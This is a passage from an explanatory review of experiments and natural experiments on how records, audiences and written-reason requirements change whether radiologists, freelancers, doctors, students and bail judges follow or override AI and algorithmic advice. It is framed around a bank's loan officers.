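Wrong AI advice caused most of the increase in errors, whether or not the results were saved. Saving them seemed to raise errors a little further. The increase in unneeded scans was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the increase in missed cancers was not (p = 0.13).

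This is the most direct evidence on how a record affects professionals who disagree with an AI, but it comes from only five radiologists. The researchers excluded a sixth, who had doubted the cover story and hadn't noticed the difference between saving and deleting. The five each read eight X-rays on which the AI raised a false alarm, making 40 decisions per session, so a gap of 5.5 percentage points is about two decisions. The gap in missed cancers is about one decision out of 20. The percentages come from a statistical model, so they don't match the counts exactly. Bernstein and colleagues had predicted both gaps in advance, which counts in their favour. But they tested the same idea twice, so a strict analyst would want p below 0.025.

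The radiologists also knew they were in a study and that nobody could sue them over it. Bernstein and colleagues think this weakened the effect, so a record would matter more in a hospital, though radiologists there might also stop thinking about the record.

Even when the researchers promised to delete the results, they said that they would compare each radiologist's performance with the others'. The radiologists also spoke their decisions aloud to the experimenter who had just read out the AI's result. The experiment therefore compared disagreements that someone heard with disagreements that someone heard and could also look up later.

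A saved AI result records less than a decision log. Nobody told the radiologists that the researchers would count their disagreements or ask for reasons. A reader would have to compare the AI's result with the radiologist's decision to notice that they differed.

Bernstein and colleagues assume that the radiologists saw agreement as the legally safe choice once the AI's result was on record, but they didn't ask the radiologists or otherwise measure this. The radiologists might also have thought that results worth saving were more reliable. Or they could have been thinking of the evaluators rather than legal risk, since the researchers describe the saved results both as part of the patient's file and as something kept for the evaluation.

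Mock-juror studies give radiologists some reason to fear blame. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that, in an experiment with more than 1,300 people, about 56% sided with the patient over a missed brain bleed when they heard nothing about AI, and half did when the AI had missed it too. The share rose to 72.9% when the AI had spotted the bleed, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

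According to *Radiologist burnout*, an article on stress in the profession, some institutions permanently keep the AI's findings on archived images, which the researchers only pretended to do. No one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison between saved and deleted results.

Drawing boxes around suspicious areas might limit the harm. When the results were saved, radiologists missed fewer cancers if the software drew these boxes on other X-rays (20.7% compared with 33.0%, p = 0.04). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on those X-rays and left more attention for the ones the AI called normal. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

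### Freelancers whose switches an evaluator could see

Almog tested the opposite kind of visibility in July 2025. He hired 450 Americans through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, to label 50 blurred images. For each image, they chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "clock", and then saw an AI's answer. If it differed from theirs, they could keep their answer or switch. Almog told them truthfully that the AI was right 85% of the time.

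All the workers earned 10 dollars, and 30% would get the chance to do the job again for 20. A human resources specialist would score each worker's anonymous profile to help decide who got the offer. For a third of the workers, the profile showed only how many of their final answers were correct. For the others, it also showed how often they had changed their answer after seeing the AI's. Almog told every worker what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been instructed to pick whoever was likely to be most accurate if they repeated the task with the same help from the AI.

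These instructions gave workers a strong reason to use the AI well, because the specialist could see their accuracy, accuracy was the official criterion, and no worker alone was as accurate as the AI.

| | Switches hidden | Switches visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
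| Correct in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The second row shows reliance as Guo and colleagues define it, which Almog could measure because every worker committed to an answer first. For every 100 images, workers whose switches were visible switched about four fewer times and got about three more answers wrong.

They spent about two seconds (10%) longer on their first answer, but the difference in first-answer accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. They also didn't get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They were right about as often as the other workers when they switched answers, but less often when they kept their own.

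Almog also checked this by simulating what would have happened if 14% of the switches made by workers whose switches were hidden had been cancelled at random. The AI had raised these workers' accuracy by 23.8 points. With the cancellations, the gain fell to 20.4 points, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers whose switches were visible. So workers who were trying to look independent did about as well as if they had rejected good and bad advice at random.

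Almog found that 24.7% of workers with hidden switches did better with the AI's help than the AI did alone (85%), compared with 18.5% of those with visible switches. The negative effect of visibility on performance did not fade within 50 images.

### What workers thought a switch would say about them

Almog expected workers to worry less if the specialist already thought well of them, so he told half of the workers with visible switches that he had assured her of their good record on Upwork. This made no clear difference. Reassured workers switched 4.6 points less often than workers whose switches were hidden, and the other workers with visible switches did so 4.0 points less often, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Many workers said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

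This resembles a manager telling Boris that she knows he is a good officer, but not that she won't mind if he changes his answer to match the software. Almog's instructions came close to telling workers that switching was fine, since only future accuracy was supposed to count, but no one promised them that the specialist would ignore how often they switched.

To find out what workers feared, Almog told them after the task that his company would leave public feedback on their Upwork profiles. They could choose one sentence for the feedback to emphasise, praising their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. Workers in the visible groups were also told that the feedback would show whether they had used the AI more or less than average.

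| Sentence chosen | Switches hidden | Switches visible |
|---|---|---|
| Strong effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in own judgment | 11.9% | 25.8% |

Almog concludes that workers feared heavy use of the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment. The choice had consequences because future employers read these profiles. But he had reminded the visible groups that heavy reliance might worry employers and that the sentence could help with this. The reminder may have created some of the concern, though it didn't single out confidence among the three traits.

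When Almog later asked 283 of the workers how important it was to signal each trait, they ranked confidence last for jobs in general and first for jobs with AI. In the end he left AI use out of the feedback because about 30% of the workers in the visible groups asked him to, and he had promised to remove it if anyone objected.

Workers also judged others harshly. Almog asked 93 returning workers to score 20 real profiles that showed only accuracy and the share of images on which the person had switched. Each evaluator would be paired with one of the people they scored, most likely someone they had ranked highly, and would earn money for each correct answer that person gave in the second job. Scores rose by about one point for each extra percentage point of accuracy and fell by 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of switching, so three more switches lowered a score slightly more than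 one more wrong answer did.

This need not be prejudice, because an evaluator could reasonably take less switching as a sign of skill, as managers do in Weitzner's model. Suppose two workers both finished with 80% correct answers, one after switching on 10% of the images and the other after switching on 40%. The first must have been right on at least 70% of the images without help, while the second may have been right on only 40%. But the next job would again include the AI's help, so final accuracy should have mattered far more than ability without it.

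A worker who expected such scores would have good reason to rely less on the AI. In Almog's model, which uses the same kind of threshold as Anna's, a penalty of 0.36 means she should keep any answer she thinks has more than a 49% chance of being right, even though the AI is right 85% of the time.

### A video call with nothing to gain

The freelancers may have avoided switching only because they thought it would hurt their chances of being rehired. Almog removed that motive in an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025). He recruited 220 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and gave them the same task. Everyone received seven dollars, plus five more if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct.

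All participants had to join a video call of a minute or two afterwards, with their cameras on, to find out whether they had won the bonus. For half of them, the researcher would also go over how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The researcher, Almog, had no power over their pay and would probably never meet them again.

Participants who expected this review switched on 39.5% of the images, compared with 44.0% for the others, and their accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9%. They lowered their chances of winning the bonus to avoid looking dependent on the AI in front of a stranger. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 who didn't. Fewer of them felt strongly that they had made good use of the AI (38 compared with 55).

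Accuracy fell by 2.7 points in both of Almog's experiments, and the fall in switching was also nearly the same across the two, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But both experiments had the same designer, images and AI, so they don't show that people would behave the same way in another task.

In the video-call experiment, the review made minority participants switch much less but hardly affected white participants. Almog calls this analysis exploratory, and in the larger Upwork experiment he found no sign that the effect depended on ethnicity. The difference would need to be replicated before a bank could reasonably plan around it.

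### Why the results point in opposite directions

The radiologists agreed with the AI more when there was a record, and the people in Almog's experiments agreed with it less when they had an audience. One explanation that fits both results is that people avoid whatever a reader of the record could hold against them, and the records in these experiments showed different things.

| | Radiologists | Almog's participants |
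|---|---|---|
| What a reader could see | The AI's result and the radiologist's decision | How often the person gave up an answer for the AI's |
| What would stand out | Rejecting the AI's advice | Giving way to the AI |
| What a reader couldn't see | Whether the radiologist had changed her mind | How often the person had held out against the AI |
| Effect of visibility | More agreement with wrong results | Less switching, lower accuracy |

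If a radiologist thought an X-ray was clear but ordered a scan after the AI called it abnormal, nothing recorded that she had changed her mind, so agreeing with the AI was an easy way to avoid trouble. When an Upwork worker switched to the AI's answer, though, the number of switches shown on his profile went up by one. If he kept his own answer, the specialist saw no sign that he and the AI had disagreed.

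Ordinary logs that store the advice and the final decision resemble the radiologists' record. A log that also stored the officer's first judgment would include what Almog's evaluators saw.

The experiments differed in more than their records. A radiologist who imagines a lawyer looking for someone to blame for an injury may want the support of a second opinion, even from a machine. The freelancers pictured a recruiter comparing them with rivals, and someone competing for a job wants to look better than the others. The radiologists were also trained professionals, while the freelancers were labelling images of bears and clocks, a task in which a single mistake does no harm.

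The possibility of being rehired is a less likely explanation for the difference, because people on the video call, whom nobody could rehire, behaved much like the Upwork workers. Timing may matter more, because Almog's participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's and the radiologists did not. Tetlock's experiment on political opinions showed that people who have committed to an answer tend to defend it when they expect an audience. The prospect of being seen to switch could have strengthened that tendency.

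With a record, radiologists missed slightly more cancers when the AI wrongly labelled a case "normal", although the gap amounts to about one decision. This fits conformity better than caution. A record might have made them more cautious, because a missed cancer can kill the patient and end in court, while an unneeded scan causes worry and expense. But more cautious radiologists should have ordered more scans whatever the AI's result was, and so missed fewer of these cancers.

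Almog's effect is better supported than Bernstein and colleagues'. Almog had 449 workers in his main analysis and found a similar result in a separate sample. Bernstein and colleagues studied five radiologists and found a difference of about two decisions. But radiologists' work is much closer to a loan officer's than that of Almog's workers, so it is hard to decide which result a bank should weigh more heavily.

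### Recording the first judgment

If a bank records its officers' own judgment before showing them the AI's advice, that record could protect them when a decision goes wrong. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty if he read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if he had also read it before seeing the AI's result.

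Boris's early answers could therefore help him in court if he overrode the software, but they could also show his manager every time he changed his mind. Whether he welcomes the extra field depends on who he expects to read the log, a court or his manager.

A log of the first judgment, the advice and the final decision would put loan officers under both kinds of pressure, because an officer who disagreed with the software would have to either override it or be seen to give way. She could avoid both only if her first judgment matched the advice, so she would have a reason to guess what the software will say and enter that as her own judgment. Her reliance would then look low and her overrides rare, and the bank would lose the independent opinion that recording the first judgment was meant to capture. Guessing the AI's answer would have brought little benefit in Almog's experiments, because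 with 16 categories and blurred images the best guess was the most likely answer, but a loan officer who has used the same software for years could often predict its advice.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out whether the content of the record explains the difference, researchers could give everyone the same task and change only what a reviewer sees. They would randomly assign participants to one of four groups and tell them exactly what the reviewer would receive. Participants in every group would record a first judgment, see the AI's advice and then decide. All the groups would need to include the first judgment because asking for it can itself change how people respond to advice.

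| The reviewer sees final accuracy and | If people avoid whatever stands out |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | The baseline |
| How often the final decision differed from the AI's advice | More switching to the AI's answer |
| How often the person switched to the AI's answer | Less switching |
| Both figures | Somewhere in between, with more first judgments that match the AI's |

If showing overrides increased switching and showing switches reduced it, the content of the record would be enough to explain why the two lines of research disagree. If both changed switching in the same direction, the disagreement would need another explanation, such as a difference in audience or profession.

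The experiment could also test the effect of the audience. Half of each group would expect an evaluator who picks people for a better-paid job, and the other half would expect an investigator who examines cases that ended badly. If fear of blame makes people conform, those expecting the investigator should switch more often, whichever figure the reviewer sees. Eight groups as large as Almog's would require about 1,200 people. Hiring that many radiologists would be very expensive, but the researchers could start with freelancers and then repeat the two most informative groups with professionals.

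The AI should be wrong often enough to show whether any extra agreement does harm. Bernstein and colleagues concentrated on the 12 X-rays that the AI got wrong, but it was right about the other 78, where a record that makes people more willing to accept advice could help. If saving the AI's results made a radiologist accept an extra 1 in 20 of the wrong results and an extra 1 in 20 of the correct ones, she would make 0.6 more mistakes over the 90 X-rays and avoid 3.9. A bank whose software was usually right could therefore approve more good loans because of a log that discouraged its officers from disagreeing, and it would find out how much harm the log had done only when the software started to go wrong.

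## Trials of requiring a written reason

A log that makes people type a reason for each override discourages them from disagreeing with the software, which can help while the software is usually right. Researchers have tested similar requirements on forecasters, doctors and students. These requirements usually improved people's choices, but when one hospital system made an alert very hard to override, some patients got drugs they needed days late.

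A reason field could change Anna's decision by making her think about why she disagrees with the software, and she may notice that she has no good answer. Late in the day, she might also accept a recommendation just to avoid typing. Or she may worry about what her manager will think of her reason.

These explanations have different implications for a bank. If writing a reason helps by making officers think, the bank could delete the reasons unread and still get better decisions. If it helps because it takes effort, any equally tedious step would work as well. If it helps because officers worry about readers, the effect should depend on who reads the reasons and fade once officers learn that nobody reads them.

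### Changing a statistical forecast

Many companies forecast demand with statistical software and let employees adjust the result. Fildes's *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* contrasts adjustments based on gut feeling with those based on information the software doesn't have, such as a planned promotion.

Goodwin (2000) tested ways to get people to adjust forecasts only when they should. Earlier research had shown that people make unnecessary changes to reliable forecasts and ignore forecasts that would have been an ideal starting point. In one version of his experiment, the statistical forecast stood unless the participant explicitly asked to change it. In another, participants had to record a reason for any change. In a third, they entered the size of their adjustment instead of a new forecast.

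Participants made better use of the statistical forecasts and were more accurate when they had to ask for a change or record a reason for it. Entering the size of the adjustment helped less.

Participants didn't have to explain why they asked to change a forecast, so a small obstacle can apparently produce some of the benefit that people credit to written reasons. Having to ask may still have made them stop and consider whether they needed the change, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of effort from the effect of thought. But they can't have improved out of fear that their reasons would look bad, because they didn't write any.

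### Antibiotics and the patient's record

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, flu and acute bronchitis, although guidelines advise against it. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of three interventions to reduce this prescribing in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. For 18 months, randomly chosen practices received one or more of the interventions, and control practices received none.

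A trial covering 248 clinicians and 16,959 visits for illnesses that didn't call for antibiotics tested three interventions. One required doctors who prescribed an antibiotic against the guidelines to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. Another suggested alternative treatments, and the third compared doctors' prescribing with that of their peers.

Inappropriate prescribing fell more in practices that required written justifications or compared doctors with their peers than in the control practices. Suggesting alternatives had no reliable effect, even though it made the recommended choice easier. Peer comparison involved no writing, so these results suggest that doctors changed their prescribing because they were concerned about how it looked to others. The doctors who had to justify themselves may also have thought harder.

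Conditions strongly favored requiring a written reason, because the advice was sound for nearly every patient with these diagnoses, and a doctor who departed from it usually knew nothing that would justify an antibiotic. A loan officer, by contrast, may know a good deal that the software doesn't.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot trial of the same interventions, shows why the control group matters. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year, but none of the three interventions was significantly associated with the drop. All the clinicians had completed a training module first, and they knew they were in a study. A bank that introduced a reason field alongside new training could easily credit the field with an improvement that would have happened without it.

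Linder, Meeker and colleagues followed the larger trial's practices for a year after the interventions stopped, in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (2017). Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reported that inappropriate prescribing rose relative to the control practices. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reported that Linder had earlier told a conference the results were durable, especially where the interventions relied on "social motivation". Both accounts could be right if the practices lost only part of their advantage.

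The rise suggests that doctors may have needed to see the request each time, rather than simply learning a better habit from it. The request may have worked by making them think, taking effort to answer or reminding them that others might read their reasons.

### When an alert is very hard to override

Typing a sentence takes little effort. Two hospitals in Philadelphia imposed a much larger burden to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic, because the combination can cause bleeding. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which randomly divided almost 2,000 clinicians into two groups.

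In the control group, a pharmacist phoned to warn clinicians who ordered both drugs. In the other group, the computer refused the order, and a clinician who thought the patient urgently needed the antibiotic had to phone the pharmacy. Clinicians could override the alert on screen for one reason, preventing a specific type of pneumonia, and they entered that reason only seven times.

Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the 194 blocked orders, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered the alert. Clinicians in both groups might speak with a pharmacist by phone, but those in the alert group had to make the call themselves. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily.

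The university's ethics board had doubted whether it was fair to leave the control group without the alert. It later stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. One got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The records did not show that any of the four developed an infection or a clot as a result, but the alerts had involved only 52 patients. The researchers could not say whether preventing the drug combination did more good than the delays did harm.

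*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, reports that almost all the alerts improved prescribing. It also mentions a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment for heart surgery patients. Advice that is right on average can therefore do harm if people find it too hard to go against.

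### What people type

A reason field may not get people to give a reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden drug alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff chose no reason for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed their own text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of these entries were nonsense, such as a row of Cs. This is consistent with staff thinking that no one will read what they type.

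In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected the reasons that clinicians at ten US sites could choose when overriding an alert. Many of the reasons were that the alert was inaccurate. Some referred the matter to another person, even though other users often couldn't see the reason.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In almost nine out of ten overrides, the reason they gave was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. An ordinary log would count these plans to decide later as disagreements with the software. The 98 typed comments were more informative. Some clinicians wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug,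 information the software might not have had.

Comments can also reveal that the software is broken. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* describes 68 cases of malfunctioning alerts collected by researchers at a Boston hospital group. Most often, users had reported the problem through the usual channels, but a student researcher found five cases by chance while reading override comments. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then checked systematically, classifying every alert rule with at least ten comments. They concluded that the comments are a rich source for finding alerts that are broken or need improvement, and recommended that hospitals regularly monitor all comments if they can.

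A bank may require a written reason for overrides both to reduce their number and to find faults in its software, but these aims conflict. An officer who accepts a bad recommendation to avoid typing a reason leaves the safety team no record of the problem. The bank will learn sooner that its software has begun to misjudge self-employed applicants, for example, if officers can object easily.

### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

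An organisation can avoid singling out disagreement by asking for a reason whether people agree or disagree. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept* with 129 students in a data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed. One of the flawed suggestions recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references.

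All 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. About half also had to write a brief justification for every decision. Those students accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86% compared with 81%), but this difference could be due to chance.

The activity was anonymous and ungraded, so the students had little reason to worry about what readers would think of them. The requirement also didn't make rejecting a suggestion more work than accepting it. This suggests that the justifications helped by making students think. But Tao and colleagues point out that writing took longer than clicking, and that the request may have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad. To separate these causes, researchers could ask one group to write an equally long text that doesn't evaluate the suggestion,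 a second to write reasons that the software deletes at once, and a third to write reasons that a named supervisor will read.

Having to click on each suggestion separately seemed to make little difference by itself. Among Tao and colleagues' students, about 31% of those who had to do this without writing reasons accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of a group who could accept everything at once. Goodwin's participants improved when they had to make a request to change the forecast, but they could leave it unchanged without making one, whereas Tao and colleagues' students had to click whichever way they decided.

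Even the students who wrote justifications didn't necessarily think hard. Sixteen percent of them still accepted every suggestion. Many justified accepting a flawed suggestion with phrases like "it's reasonable" or repeated the benefits the AI had claimed. Of those who rejected the suggestion with the dubious theory, only 14 questioned whether the theory was true. More often, students rejected the suggestion because it contradicted their hypothesis or seemed irrelevant. They made the right decision, but the same reasoning could lead them to reject a sound objection to their work.

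The benefit would also be smaller with a better AI. If only one suggestion in ten were flawed, a drop of 24 percentage points in accepting flawed suggestions would prevent about 2.4 bad decisions for every 100 justifications students wrote. Students who didn't accept every suggestion took a median of about five minutes to make the eight decisions with justifications and two minutes without. Tao and colleagues mention that some Australian university teachers already require students to keep a "decision log" with 50 to 75 words on each AI output. A loan officer who had to write a reason for each of 40 applications a day would probably soon start reusing sentences.

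### When a tax on disagreement helps

The threshold model for Anna's overrides shows how the two kinds of requirement differ. Let $d$ be the cost to her of giving a reason for an override and $e$ the cost of giving one for accepting the recommendation. As before, $p$ is the probability she gives to the software being right, and $o$ and $f$ are her losses from a wrong override and a wrong acceptance. Leaving image concerns aside, she overrides when

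$$po + d < (1-p)f + e, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{f+e-d}{o+f}.$$

If both reasons are equally burdensome for her, $d$ and $e$ cancel and she decides as she would without any requirement, unless writing changes her view of the case. If she has to explain only overrides, $e$ is zero and the requirement discourages them. With $o = f = 1$ and $d = 0.2$, her threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

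Requiring a written reason for both accepting and overriding may remove only part of the extra burden on overriding. Students in Tao and colleagues' study could justify accepting a suggestion by repeating its rationale, and an officer could copy the software's explanation in the same way. If the burden is 0.05 for accepting and 0.2 for overriding, her threshold for accepting is 0.425, still well below 0.5.

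Whether requiring a written reason for overrides improves Anna's decisions depends on how well she judges her own information. Suppose that in 20 of 100 cases she thinks the software has a 45% chance of being right. She would override it in all 20 if she didn't have to write a reason, and in none of them if she did.

| Software's real chance of being right in these 20 cases | Right decisions if Anna overrides | Right decisions if she accepts | Effect of the tax |
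|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, as she thinks | 11 | 9 | 2 more mistakes |
| 65%, because she overrates her own judgment | 7 | 13 | 6 fewer mistakes |

Requiring a written reason for disagreeing with the software helps when its advice is good and people trust their own weak hunches, but does harm when their doubts are well founded. It doesn't change Anna's decision when she is nearly sure the software is wrong, unless the requirement is very burdensome, as it was when clinicians had to phone the pharmacy.

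People sometimes override AI so poorly that discouraging overrides would reduce mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of data, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about 68% of their overrides were mistakes. If a reason requirement had stopped a quarter of these overrides at random, participants would have avoided about 5.2 mistakes per 100 trials and made about 2.4 new ones by following wrong advice. More detailed advice and explanations led participants to follow correct advice more often, but did not noticeably improve their ability to tell it from wrong advice.

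A bank could try to discourage hunches more than well-founded objections by changing the question it asks. If officers have to write what they know that the software doesn't, one who has just seen the applicant's new employment contract can answer in a few words, while one with only a vague feeling will struggle. The bank shouldn't try to list every acceptable answer in advance, though. The Philadelphia alert accepted only one valid reason on screen, and clinicians whose patients needed the drug for any other reason had to phone. An open question has a drawback too, because an experienced officer may rightly distrust an application long before she can say what is wrong with it.

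## Bail judges and sports umpires compared with a machine

Most people in the experiments so far knew that researchers were studying them. Bail judges and sports umpires make decisions with real consequences, and computers have assessed many of the same defendants and balls. When a state starts giving judges computer-generated recommendations, or a league lets players appeal to a camera system, researchers can compare professionals' decisions before and after. Economists call this a natural experiment. It shows what people do when their jobs and reputations are at stake, but other things usually change at the same time.

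### Judges facing re-election

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether he must post money (bail) first. In some courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judge can override the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang asked whether judges use these recommendations more effectively when the public is watching.

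Angelova and colleagues examined 38,953 bail hearings from November 2016 to July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced re-election in 2017. In an online appendix, the researchers report that the algorithm recommended detention for a fifth of the defendants. Judges released 67% of these defendants and detained 12% of those the algorithm recommended releasing. Overall, judges overrode the algorithm in 23% of cases.

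Angelova and colleagues compared how the two groups of judges changed their decisions from quarter to quarter around the election. A crime wave or a crowded jail would affect both groups, so it should explain little of any difference between them. Just before the election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual decisions shortly afterwards, which suggests they hadn't come to trust the algorithm more. Pretrial misconduct changed little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny, at least from competitive partisan elections, won't make judges use algorithms more effectively.

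The finding about misconduct is weaker than it sounds, because even a large change in these decisions would affect few defendants. The algorithm recommended detaining only a fifth of defendants. If judges released 10 percentage points fewer of that group, about two more in every hundred defendants would stay in jail. If half of those additional detainees would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime, misconduct would fall by one percentage point, which would be hard to detect in the 9,513 cases that the 17 judges heard over nearly three years.

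As an election approaches, more people look at a judge's decisions, and at the same time she has more to lose if they disapprove. The court kept the same kind of records throughout, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when an organisation starts to keep a log. The closest parallel in a bank would be an officer whose decisions have been logged for years and whose contract is now up for renewal.

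The judges may have been trying to look tough rather than deferring to the algorithm. An opponent could put a released defendant's next crime in a campaign leaflet, so detention was the safer choice for a judge's career, whatever the algorithm recommended. A judge who wanted only to look tough would have overridden fewer recommendations to detain, and so would one who wanted to be seen agreeing with the algorithm.

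### A recommendation without a new risk score

In Kentucky the two motives conflicted, because the new recommendations were lenient. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a state law that took effect in June 2011. Court employees were already scoring defendants from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly about their criminal history. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, an employee phoned a judge, described the case and could mention the risk level. The judge decided within a few minutes.

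The law kept the same checklist but recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money, which Albright calls lenient bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

Because the scores stayed the same, Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a risk estimate. Other researchers have found this difficult. In one study she cites, US immigration officials released half as many people after their system stopped recommending release, but the system's risk predictions changed at the same time.

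Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She first compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who received the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. She then looked only at defendants near the cut-off between 13 and 14 points. After the law, those just below it received lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because the two groups were labelled "moderate" and "high" and more of the defendants just above the cut-off had earlier felony convictions. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

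| Defendants | Received lenient bail without the recommendation | Estimated increase from the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| All low-risk and moderate-risk | 31% | 15 points |
| Minor charge and no risk factors | 66% | 14 to 15 points |
| Near the cut-off between moderate and high | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points |

The last row gives a range because the law also changed in another way. Court employees didn't have to tell judges the risk level until June 2011, so some judges may have started using the scores and the recommendations at the same time. Albright estimated how often this happened from the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that cut-off changed judges' decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, so judges seem to have already used the labels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% gives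 the lower figure of 4.6 points. The recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common near the cut-off where the recommendation changes.

The second row addresses the same problem more simply. A judge hardly needs a label to see that a first-time defendant with a minor charge is low risk, yet the recommendation changed decisions in these cases too.

Judges still kept a good deal of independence. If lenient bail rose from 31% to about 46% among the defendants for whom the law recommended it, judges still rejected the recommendation in more than half of these cases, even though they had to say a few words to a court employee to do so.

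### How well the data support a story about blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation takes some of the blame for an error off the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the legislature recommended release. In the threshold model of Anna's overrides, this lowers $f$, her loss from wrongly following the recommendation, so she needs stronger doubts to override it.

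Albright's statistics rule out the possibility that recommendations influenced judges only by informing them of a defendant's risk. If that were so, the recommendations should have had almost no effect on judges who already knew his risk level. Fear of blame is one remaining explanation, but there are others. Some judges may have felt that they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, even if nobody would ever criticise them. Others may have inferred that lawmakers considered moderate-risk defendants safe to release, which they couldn't have learned from the label alone. And since the duty to give a reason was introduced together with the recommendation, some judges may have gone along simply to end the phone call sooner.

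Her direct evidence for blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York City said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail killed people, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist asked how anyone could let a student go after a program had rated the student high risk. These anecdotes show that professionals think about blame, but not that blame affected the decisions in Kentucky.

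The result for minor charges doesn't quite fit this explanation. Judges had the least to fear from releasing these defendants, yet lenient bail increased about as much for this group as for the whole sample. Fear of blame could still have played a part, because judges had previously refused lenient bail to a third of such defendants, perhaps because they were too cautious. But respect for the law or a wish to save effort would explain the similar increases more simply.

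### Who would stop overriding

If a log makes professionals override less, the effect on their decisions depends on how good their overrides were. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025), another study of bail, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of that 90% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

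Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to find this out, because a court learns whether a defendant misbehaves only if it releases him. Their evidence on why judges differ is only suggestive, but the better judges seem to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacks and to overreact less to striking events. As an example of overreaction, Albright cites an earlier finding by the same researchers that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

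Suppose each of a bank's ten loan officers disagrees with the software in 100 cases. Anna is right in 70 of hers. Each of the other nine is right in 45, so the software is right in the remaining 55.

| Who overrides the software when they disagree | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All ten officers | 475 |
| Nobody | 525 |
| Only Anna | 565 |
| Everyone except Anna | 435 |

A log that ended all overrides would raise accuracy, and the bank might count it as a success. But the bank would lose Anna's 40 good decisions, and the safety team would no longer hear from the one officer who notices when the software is wrong. If only Anna stopped overriding, the bank would do worse than before.

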